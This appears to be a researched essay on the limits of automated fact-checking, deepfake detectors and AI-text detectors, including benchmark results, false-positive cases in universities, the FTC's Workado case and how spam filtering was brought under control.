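Full Fact's 2016 forecast of automatic verdicts has largely come true, about nine years later than the charity expected. Anyone on X can now submit a claim in ordinary language and get a verdict in about a minute. These verdicts agree with professional fact-checkers nearly as often as the fact-checkers agree with one another. The kind of "end-to-end" system that Hassan and colleagues described now exists, though it often gives readers no source to check.

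The main technical limit on chatbots is the evidence available about new events. Someone still has to establish what happened, and fewer organisations are doing so. Ryan (2026) counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing, in *2026 census*. The decline is gradual, with 437 projects still active.

Several other limits come from how X runs its systems, and a better model would not remove them. X could let AI writers work on posts sooner, let approved confirmations appear and stop Grok from relying on unapproved notes. Showing more notes, and showing them faster, would be harder to do safely, because the rule that opponents must agree on a note hides many useful ones but also kept the false Boston note off MSNBC's footage.

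More AI notes also need more people to rate them. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. The shortfall may have other causes, but if people who once rated notes now ask Grok instead, AI writers will add notes to a system with fewer volunteers to rate them.

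## Deepfake detectors

Grok and the volunteers on X judged the Boston protest video by what other people had reported about it. A deepfake detector examines only the file and estimates whether AI made or altered its picture, video or sound. It doesn't need a published fact-check, and unlike a watermark reader, it doesn't need the generator's maker to have added a mark.

### What a detector learns

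Developers train a detector by giving a neural network many labelled examples of real and fake media. Training adjusts the network until its scores separate the two groups. The developers don't specify which differences to use, so the network can rely on any that distinguish the examples.

Many of these differences come from how generators build a picture. Generators often compose a small version and then enlarge it, which leaves faint, regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that older generators, the diffusion models that replaced them and face-swapping programs each leave a different statistical fingerprint. A detector trained to recognise one may fail on another.

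The detection company BitMind tested its own detector on images from 21 generators and reported the results in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026). The detector separated fakes from real pictures almost perfectly for 18 of the generators, with an AUC of at least 0.999, but its AUC for a generator called Hourglass was only 0.856. Hourglass produces pixels directly, without the final decoding step that most of the others use, and Miyachi and Uys suspect that the detector relies partly on traces of that step. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the result, because the detector did well on a few other generators that also lack the step.

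Compression can erase the traces. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 face-swapped images for the identity-verification company Sumsub and ran six open detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors scored an AUC above 0.6. One detector, SBI, looks for flaws such as the seam where a new face meets the old picture. It scored 0.857 on the original images but 0.361, which is worse than guessing, on versions shrunk to 128 pixels, according to figures that Miyachi and Uys reproduce. Another detector, MAT, did slightly better on compressed images than on the originals, so the damage depends on which traces a detector uses.

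A detector can also learn an incidental pattern in its training data. If the fake images are more heavily compressed than the real ones, the detector can score well by measuring compression, but it will then mistake real photographs for fakes when a platform has compressed them.

### Facebook's challenge and Intel's FakeCatcher

In December 2019 Facebook, now Meta, opened a competition with $1 million in prizes for software that could spot fake videos. The company had hired about 3,500 actors, altered footage of them with several deepfake programs and released 115,000 clips for training. Participants numbering 2,114 had submitted 35,109 models by the end of March 2020.

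Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test set, which entrants could use to compare their models during the competition, was right 82.56% of the time. Facebook then ran the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, including clips from the internet, makeup tutorials and videos with extra distortions. The winner on these videos, entered by the engineer Selim Seferbekov, was right 65.18% of the time. It had ranked fourth on the public set, and the model that finished second had ranked 37th. With so many models competing on one public set, some were bound to suit it through luck or repeated adjustment.

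Facebook called detection "still very much an unsolved problem" in its announcement. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, was less careful, telling reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy", according to VentureBeat, which repeated the figure in its headline. Fortune (2020) reported the 65% result, along with Schroepfer's more modest argument that an imperfect detector could still deter unskilled forgers and reduce human reviewers' workload.

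Intel's FakeCatcher, announced in November 2022, looks for signs of life rather than traces of forgery. A face changes colour very slightly as blood flows through it, and Intel's researchers reasoned that a deepfake would lack this signal. This method might cope better with new generators, at least until one reproduces the colour changes. Intel claimed 96% accuracy and suggested that social media platforms could use FakeCatcher to stop people uploading harmful deepfakes.

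In July 2023 the BBC tested FakeCatcher on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It caught all but one of the fakes, but also called several real videos fake. Compression also hurts this method, because blood flow, its evidence that a face is real, is harder to see in a pixelated video. Ilke Demir, who designed the detector, defended its caution and said that calling a video fake was different from warning that it might be.

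A dozen clips are too few to give a reliable error rate. But Intel's own figure also fell, to 91%, when the company tested FakeCatcher on 140 fakes meant to represent real-world conditions, together with their real counterparts. If the detector misjudged real and fake videos at the same 9% rate, and 1% of uploads were fake, a platform that blocked every flagged video would block about ten real videos for each fake. Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that he didn't doubt Intel's original statistics but did doubt their relevance to the real world.

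### Deepfake-Eval-2024

A fairer test would use fakes that people had come across. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from material that users flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on social media or by submitting it to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service initially used by journalists and fact-checkers. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

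Seven people labelled the collection by searching for original versions, reading published fact-checks and looking for signs such as lips out of step with speech. They dropped any item they could not classify. Chandra and colleagues then ran three open detectors for each medium without further training. They also retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, and tried 22 commercial detectors from seven companies.

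| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on earlier benchmarks, average AUC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Same models on Deepfake-Eval-2024, average AUC | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Best open model after retraining, accuracy | 75% | 86% | 69% |
| Best commercial model, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the open models' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual scores they list give a fall of about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The image detectors lost more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

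The commercial tools did much better but stayed below 90%, the minimum accuracy that Chandra and colleagues estimate for human forensic analysts. They based this estimate on a recheck of a tenth of the labels, in which the labellers disagreed on fewer than 10%. The estimate is rough because labellers can agree on a wrong label, and because the team had already removed the items it found impossible to judge.

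The commercial audio score is probably too high, because when the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if they heard something wrong with it and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. But people often submitted files because they could not judge them by eye or ear, so the whole collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed.

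Some of the errors suggest easy ways to evade detection. Even after retraining, the audio models were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which forgers often add anyway. Video models performed poorly when only some of the faces in a scene were fake, because their designers had generally assumed that a video was either altered throughout or not at all.

*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) showed that part of the gap between open and commercial image detectors came from poor tuning. One simple method had scored 63% after retraining. Calling every image fake would have scored 61%, and the retrained model had learned to do more or less that. The researchers raised its accuracy to 81%, one point below the best commercial tool, by adjusting settings such as how fast the model learned and by starting from newer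 image models.

Castaneda and colleagues trained their detector on the collection's own training images, so it had already seen the kind of fakes it would meet. Their result shows that a cheap, open detector can compete when someone supplies recent, realistic examples, but it doesn't explain the collapse of the open models as first released. They also report that their detector could catch more than 30% of the fakes without any false alarms, and suggest that platforms could use that setting to filter fakes without human review. But the test contained only about 300 real images. A detector that wrongly flags one real image in 500 would have roughly an even chance of getting through 300 without a false alarm, yet it would still flag a great many real images on a large network.

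### The tests of 2026

By July 2026, buyers could choose between specialist commercial services, free open detectors and general-purpose AI models that can examine pictures. VendorBench-100, which Deshmukh and colleagues published that month, compares 36 of these on the same 100 images. Because 79 of the images are fake and 21 are real, a program that calls every image fake would be 79% accurate.

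| | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real photos wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything fake | 79% | 100% | 21 of 21 | 0.50 |
| Neural Defend (commercial) | 96% | 99% | 3 of 21 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 85% | 84% | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| Hive (commercial) | 45% | 30% | 0 of 21 | 0.90 |
| dima806 (open) | 81% | 100% | 19 of 21 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5.2 (general-purpose) | 71% | 90% | 21 of 21 | 0.47 |

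The detector dima806 had far higher accuracy than Hive, but it labeled almost every picture fake. Hive labeled no real pictures as fake and ranked fakes above real pictures about 90% of the time. It caught few fakes because most of them scored below the test's 50% threshold. Someone with access to the scores could catch more by lowering the threshold, but a user who sees only the verdict cannot.

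Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that Neural Defend and Reality Defender are the only two systems an organisation could plausibly trust without human review. That seems too generous, given that both wrongly flagged at least about one in ten real photographs. The test was also small, and they deliberately made it difficult, describing it as a stress test rather than an estimate of accuracy in use. They ran each model once, and 78 images were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side.

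The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes a broader and more encouraging test, with more than 1,000 scans by over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools quickly identified a simple picture of two people laughing as AI-made, though ChatGPT failed to do so moments after creating it. The tools had more trouble with a fictional harbour scene, perhaps because some were trained mostly on faces.

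The tools did best on audio. Seven could check it, and the best two, from Sensity and Resemble.ai, identified AI voices and music with high confidence even after heavy alteration. They also recognised the real voices. This matters because voice cloning is already common in telephone scams, and a bank checking calls can have staff follow up an alert before anyone acts on it.

The New York Times found that the tools were generally better at recognising real images than fake ones. NewsGuard found more false alarms when it tested them on photographs from a war. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a test of five tools on 15 authentic pictures related to the US-Iran war. The tools wrongly called the pictures AI-generated in 10 of 75 checks (13%). ScamAI, which advertises "industry-leading accuracy", was wrong about six of the 15,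 while Hive and Sightengine made no such mistakes.

Fifteen photographs are too few to show which tool is best, but they are the kind of picture people argue about. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged three of them. Its chief executive told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can mislead a detector, and that photographs from conflict zones often have several of these features.

Avoiding false alarms meant missing some fakes. When NewsGuard used AI to change what the photographs showed, for instance by adding a missile strike, Sightengine caught only five of the 15 altered versions. AI or Not caught all 15 and had wrongly flagged just one original. But it labelled 87% of the photographs as AI-generated after NewsGuard had merely improved the lighting and blurred the background. Sightengine and Hive did so for 27%.

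Those last verdicts are mistakes only if the question is whether the events in the photographs were real. They were, but AI had changed the pixels. A detector's percentage is about the pixels, while most people who consult one during a war want to know about the events. The tools don't state how much alteration they count as AI-generated, and at least one disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images in the test.

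### Detectors that keep learning

If new generators make old detectors obsolete, an obvious remedy is to keep training the detectors. BitMind does this through an open competition. Some participants earn rewards for fakes that fool the current detectors, while others compete to build detectors that catch them. The fakes in the contest change about every four hours, and BitMind periodically turns the winning detector into a commercial product.

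Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of a detector on a fixed collection of media from recent generators. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The later versions had trained on other output from the same generators, so the gains show that updating works once examples are available, but not that the detector can recognize output from a generator it hasn't trained on.

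In a second test, Miyachi and Uys ran the April version, without updates, on fakes that participants made more than two months later. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with little decline over the three weeks they examined. This is good evidence that a detector can stay useful for a few months between updates. But the fakes came from the same competition that supplied the detector's training data, and the test included no real pictures, so it could not measure false alarms.

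BitMind's detector also matched the best commercial tool on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and slightly exceeded it on the videos. When Miyachi and Uys limited false alarms to 1% of real items, the detector caught 58% of the fake images and only 24% of the fake videos. If 1% of the videos on a platform were fake, about four in five of the videos it flagged would still be real.

### Discrediting real images

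A false alarm can do more harm than a missed fake when someone wants to deny that an event happened. During the 2026 war, rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself in a café to show that he was well. Users ran it through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and circulated the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other footage from the café confirmed the video was real. A filter or light edit seemed to have blurred the background.

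Other accusers made mistakes without using a detector. In March 2026, a user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" of photographs that Erfan Kouchari had taken after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, and claimed they showed that the pictures were AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that two specialists examined the heatmaps and found that they did not resemble real forensic output. One of the specialists, Demir, who by then headed a start-up working on the origins of media, thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated.

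Kouchari published his unedited pictures beside the processed versions, and later deleted the post. A second photographer had recorded the same scene from another position seconds after Kouchari did. Together, these were much stronger evidence than any detector could offer, but many people already distrusted Kouchari's employer, a news outlet affiliated with the Iranian state.

The same month, an account calling itself a research institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique that looks for areas of a picture that respond differently to compression and so may have come from elsewhere. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, rather than the original photograph, and taking a screenshot creates compression marks of its own. The thread drew more than 600,000 views, and anlen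 and Alimardani write that the false conclusion had taken hold among Iranians abroad before the newspaper's correction reached them.

A better detector might have helped with the Netanyahu video, but it would have done little about the heatmaps, which only needed to look technical to be convincing, or about people applying a sound method to the wrong file. Deceivers benefit when people doubt evidence in general, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend", and each published percentage gives them another authority to cite.

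### The Oversight Board on Meta's labels

Platforms can fail to label a fake even after people have recognised it. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled on a video from the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. The video, on a Facebook page that posed as a news source, appeared to show ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa and had more than 700,000 views.

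The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes the many chances Meta missed to act on one video. Commenters pointed out that it was AI-made, six users reported the post, and the news agency AFP had debunked a nearly identical video. Meta's software sent the post to outside fact-checkers, but they had more material than they could review and never reached it. When the Board took up the case, Meta argued that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

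Meta could automatically label only still images, and only if they carried the right metadata. A video received a label if the person posting it admitted to using AI or if Meta's policy staff examined it, which they rarely did. The Board found this system "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the volume of AI-made material in a conflict, and ruled that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta eventually labelled it correctly. But according to the decision, the video disappeared without a label when Meta disabled three accounts behind the page, after the Board asked about them.

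The Board told Meta to invest in stronger detectors for images, audio and video, and to give its staff more ways to label a fake once someone has spotted it. The second change would probably have been enough for the Haifa video. The Board will consider its advice on detectors carried out only when Meta publishes data on the new tools' performance by country and language, with comparable figures from before it introduced them.

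## Detectors for AI-written text

Detectors for AI-written text look for patterns in word choice and, like deepfake detectors, need no watermark. They have less evidence to examine than image detectors do, because a photograph has millions of pixels in which a generator can leave traces, while a 500-word essay has only its words, all of which a person could have chosen. Universities began using text detectors within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so false positives soon led to accusations against individual students.

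### Predictability and paired examples

One design measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The detector runs a passage through such a model and notes the probability, p, of each word the writer actually used. The usual summary is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p).

A text's perplexity is 5 if a language model typically gave its words a chance of 1 in 5, and 50 if the chance was typically 1 in 50. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

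*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes two refinements. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models, which helps separate unusual writing from an unusual subject. Fast-DetectGPT scores the passage and many altered versions of it. A chatbot's wording tends to be more probable than the altered versions, while a person's often isn't.

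The other design trains a classifier on examples. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes how the company split human-written texts into a prompt and a response, then had various language models respond to the same prompts. The human and AI responses covered the same subject, so the classifier had to learn differences of style. The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector, also train their classifier further on the human texts that are hardest for it to classify.

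Both designs are less reliable on short texts. A perplexity score is an average, and its random error shrinks only with the square root of the text's length, so the score for a 50-word comment is about four times as noisy as the score for an 800-word essay. A short text also gives a classifier fewer stylistic patterns to detect.

Formulaic writing leaves little room for style. OpenAI's extreme example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. A student quoted in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) gave a more ordinary example: "how am I meant to write someone's heart rate in a different way?"

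Editing produces texts that are partly human and partly AI-written. Rewording a chatbot's draft makes it less predictable, while people who ask a chatbot to tidy their own writing end up with more predictable text. A classifier trained on purely human and purely AI texts has no correct label for either result.

### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI released its classifier on 31 January 2023 and published its error rates the same day. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, in a class where one essay in ten came from a chatbot, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would be ones students had written themselves.

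In the announcement, OpenAI called the classifier "not fully reliable" and warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. OpenAI also said that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, performed worse in languages other than English, and was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer about text unlike its training data. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

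OpenAI did not overpromise here, since it had published the figures that made the tool look poor. Some users apparently expected more. CoinGeek's *OpenAI pulls plug on AI detection tool over low accuracy rate* (2023) reported that professors had relied on the classifier to spot AI-written work, but gave no numbers, and good evidence about how they used it is scarce. OpenAI said it had released the tool to learn whether imperfect detectors were useful. That was a reasonable question, but because the tool was on a free public website, teachers could act on its scores before anyone had answered it.

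### Turnitin and the one per cent

Turnitin already sold plagiarism-checking software to universities when it added an AI detector in April 2023. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023), the detector had reviewed more than 65 million papers by July, and almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had switched it on. The company says the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents.

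Even a 1% false positive rate produces many errors across a university. If students submit 100,000 honest essays, the detector will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. A student who writes 40 honest essays has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of being wrongly flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

That 33% holds only if errors are independent, so that a false flag on one essay makes the next no more likely. They probably aren't, because a student's style carries over from essay to essay. Suppose that 5% of students write in a way that gives each of their essays a 20% chance of a false flag, and that the detector never wrongly flags anyone else. The overall rate is still 1%, but only about 5% of students ever receive a false flag, and they average eight each over 40 essays. A disciplinary panel might well take eight flags as strong confirmation of guilt, although they all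 result from the same weakness in the detector.

Turnitin soon qualified its claim. In May 2023 the company reported that real-world use was "yielding different results from our lab" (Turnitin, 2023). It ran 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false positives when the detector scored less than 20% of a document as AI-written. The company marked those scores with an asterisk, raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, and changed how it handled opening and closing sentences, which had produced extra false positives. The claim of less than 1% false positives now applied only to scores above 20%. In July 2024 the software stopped showing a percentage for lower scores, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*.

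The company also published a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* explains that this means about 4% of the sentences the software highlights are human-written. That is the complement of precision, not a false positive rate, so it would rise in a class where few students used AI. A teacher who knew the usual definition could easily misread the figure.

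Turnitin's claim that its document-level error rate is below 1% may well be correct. By July 2023, Turnitin had flagged 10.3% of papers as at least 20% AI-written. If the claim is correct, at most about one in ten of those flags was wrong, but that could still be as many as 650,000 papers.

### Accusations and withdrawals

Bergin reported for Australia's ABC that internal documents from Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. However, emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicated that staff regularly relied on the score alone.

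Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, which she believes was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job. The university dropped the detector in March 2025. The dismissals don't show the detector's error rate, because a panel may dismiss a case against a student who used AI or uphold one against a student who didn't.

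Turnitin's AI detector gave a score of 100% to a history essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University. He denied using AI, and two other detectors that his parents tried gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. Newsday reported that the essay had also raised suspicion because it seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student. In January 2026 a New York judge annulled the university's finding and ordered it to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Randy Sue Marber, 2026). The professor who made the accusation had later encouraged him to contest it, the university had denied him an adviser, and the same official had both issued the decision and handled the appeal.

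The judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector was reliable. The parents' two results don't settle the matter either. One came from ZeroGPT, and *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that this tool missed most of the computer science and physics abstracts that ChatGPT had completed or polished.

Several universities have stopped using Turnitin's detector. Baylor University cited uncertainty about accuracy (*Turnitin AI Expiration*, 2023), and the University of Waterloo cited research on unreliability and bias (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). Washington State University followed in February 2026. Davis named six other large American universities that had banned its use in misconduct cases (*Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, 2026).

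Davis calculated that a 1% error rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments that Washington State checked in autumn 2024. That figure is slightly too high because it counts every assessment as human-written, and the university did not itself measure the error rate. Some staff were unhappy to lose the detector mid-semester. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) includes the objection that not every course can replace written work with in-person tests.

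The University of Southampton is leaving Turnitin because the company might train AI on students' work, rather than because of concerns about accuracy, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026).

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, advertised a detector that could tell human from AI text "with 98.3% accuracy", and for a time sold unlimited use for $49 a month. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The US Federal Trade Commission disputed both claims in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

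According to the complaint, Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text and never tested the detector on marketing copy, which was mostly what its customers submitted. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

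In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement that bars Workado from advertising a detector's accuracy without reliable evidence, and it made the order final that August. The April announcement carelessly gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said that it "did no better than a coin toss", but 53% was the true positive rate. If the 74.5% overall accuracy came from the same test, and half of that test was human-written, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, far better than a coin toss. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was still indefensible, because the detector missed almost half of the AI-written texts its customers wanted to find.

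### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from the 2023 paper *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%. This suggests that predictable wording caused the false flags, since people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words.

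Those detectors are now old, and a much larger retest had different results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, about half of them from abroad. Each application contained at least five essays. Three years of applications predated ChatGPT, so any flag on those was almost certainly false. GPTZero, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of more errors for international applicants or for those who had taken a language test.

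This is good evidence that bias on the scale seen in 2023 is not inherent in text detection. But applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many undergraduates, and they had months to polish their essays. The results also don't cover Turnitin's detector. Bias is also hard to identify in current data. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, but even an unbiased detector would flag international students more often if more of them used AI.

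### How good the newer detectors are

Early commercial detectors missed most AI text. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* found that in 2023 GPTZero correctly identified 98% of human-written abstracts but only 24% of those that ChatGPT had written, completed or polished. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that detectors had improved greatly. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four recent AI models write a counterpart to each. The table gives the results at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

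| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, from best to worst AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.AI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open detector, which other developers had trained on output from the much older GPT-2, labeled nearly everything as AI-written. Pangram and GPTZero made few errors, whether flagging human text or missing AI text. Jabarian and Imas also report miss rates near zero for Pangram, but these rates depend on thresholds they chose separately for each genre, using the same texts they then scored. A teacher applying one threshold to student essays would get slightly worse results.

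The AI texts were then put through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI prose to evade detectors. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten texts in most categories. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Turnitin added detection of humanizers in August 2025.

Other tests support these results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked 200 human texts with Pangram and GPTZero and found no false positives. Pangram's developers had claimed 99% accuracy in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), and the independent results largely support that claim. The same report gave Originality.AI a false positive rate of 9.24%, about 80 times what Jabarian and Imas measured a year later. The developers may have tested competitors less fairly than their own product, or the competitors may have improved quickly.

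Pangram now claims to misjudge about one human text in 10,000, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. A test of 2,000 texts is too small to confirm this. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 would still have about a 14% chance of passing Jabarian and Imas's test without an error. Pangram's actual error rate appears to be higher than it claims, at least for admissions essays. If the rate were one in 10,000, about 0.05% of applicants with five essays would receive a false flag. Isley and colleagues found six times that share.

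### Weak spots

The remaining errors tend to come from texts that don't fit the tests. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals. After an AI model had lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if a university bans all AI editing, but they are false accusations if it forbids only ghostwriting and allows students to correct their grammar with AI.

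A detector's error rate also depends on how a user reads its labels. The low error rates that Isley and colleagues report count only essays labelled as AI-written, and for GPTZero only those labelled with high confidence. When they also counted lower-confidence verdicts and essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Before their analysis, they removed headers, formatting marks and copies of the essay question, which changed the label on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else. A teacher who uploads a file with the question still at the top may therefore get a less accurate result than the published tests suggest.

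Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 articles Pangram had called AI-written, GPTZero classed 108 as human-written. Either tool could be wrong about any of the 108. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, is a co-author of the paper. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer reports that a reader accused him of using AI and that Pangram rated a section of one of his essays 100% AI-written. He insists that he wrote every word, but outsiders cannot check, and he expected that his denial would not persuade them.

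### What a score can justify

Detector scores are most reliable for groups, because estimating how many people used AI doesn't require knowing which individuals were wrongly flagged. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with fewer than 1% before ChatGPT. Even if errors were as common in 2025 as before ChatGPT, they could explain only about one in 70 of the flagged applicants, so the rise in AI use is real.

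In an individual case, a confident flag from a strong detector on several hundred words of unedited prose is now substantial evidence that AI wrote them. It is a good reason to ask for drafts or have the student explain the essay, but it cannot show whether the student broke a rule. This limit matters more as partial use of AI becomes normal. According to Turnitin figures reported in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026), 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI, but only 10% were more than 80% AI-written. Most of the submissions that involved AI therefore mixed it with human writing, which detectors handle worst. A low score is weaker evidence than a flag, because the student may have used a humanizer to get it.

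Abandoning detectors does not by itself make accusations fairer. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers had an AUC of only 0.70, and about a third of the essays they thought were AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Applicants marked down this way never learn of the suspicion, so they cannot respond to it.

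A detector score can support a misconduct case only alongside other evidence, such as a student's inability to explain the essay. Washington State University never allowed a score as the only evidence, but instructors kept submitting cases with nothing else. Between 2023 and 2025, its hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they heard because the instructor had offered only a detector score.

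## Two fixes that worked: spam filters and image matching

Blockchain news records, AI labels and deepfake detectors attracted attention partly because they disappointed. Technology that works tends to drop out of the news, so any list of well-known fixes will probably contain too many failures. Spam filters and software that recognises known child abuse images have both worked for years. Choosing them because they worked creates the opposite bias, so we can't use them to estimate how often technical fixes succeed. We can still use them to identify which conditions helped, and then check whether the disappointing fixes lacked those conditions.

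### The 2004 prediction

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told a group at the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* reports that he wanted to make senders prove themselves, either by solving a puzzle that only a human could manage or by having their computers do a calculation that was trivial for a few messages but would take too much computing power for millions. He thought a third method, making strangers pay the recipient for unwanted mail, was the most promising, and predicted that it would be "dominant" in the long run.

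It never was, and spam did not go away. The filtering company Brightmail put it at about 60% of email when Gates spoke, according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. Microsoft later reported 97%, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. For 2025, the security company Kaspersky (2026) reports 44.99%. These companies see different traffic, so the figures don't show a trend.

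In 2004 a Microsoft spokesman made a softer promise, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level", which was much closer to what happened. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* observed that whether Gates was right depended on what "solving" meant, since spam still used a lot of bandwidth and storage but people with modern filters saw far less of it. Gates overpromised, but engineers then largely brought spam under control by means other than the one he favoured.

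### How a mail provider sorts messages

Gmail, which has more than 2.5 billion users, combines several kinds of evidence:

- Authentication: the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (a standard called SPF), and its servers sign each message cryptographically (DKIM). Under a third standard, DMARC, the address the reader sees must match a domain that passed one of these checks.
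- Reputation: Gmail tracks how often recipients mark a sender's messages as spam.
- Content: a machine-learning filter examines the message for signs of spam or impersonation.

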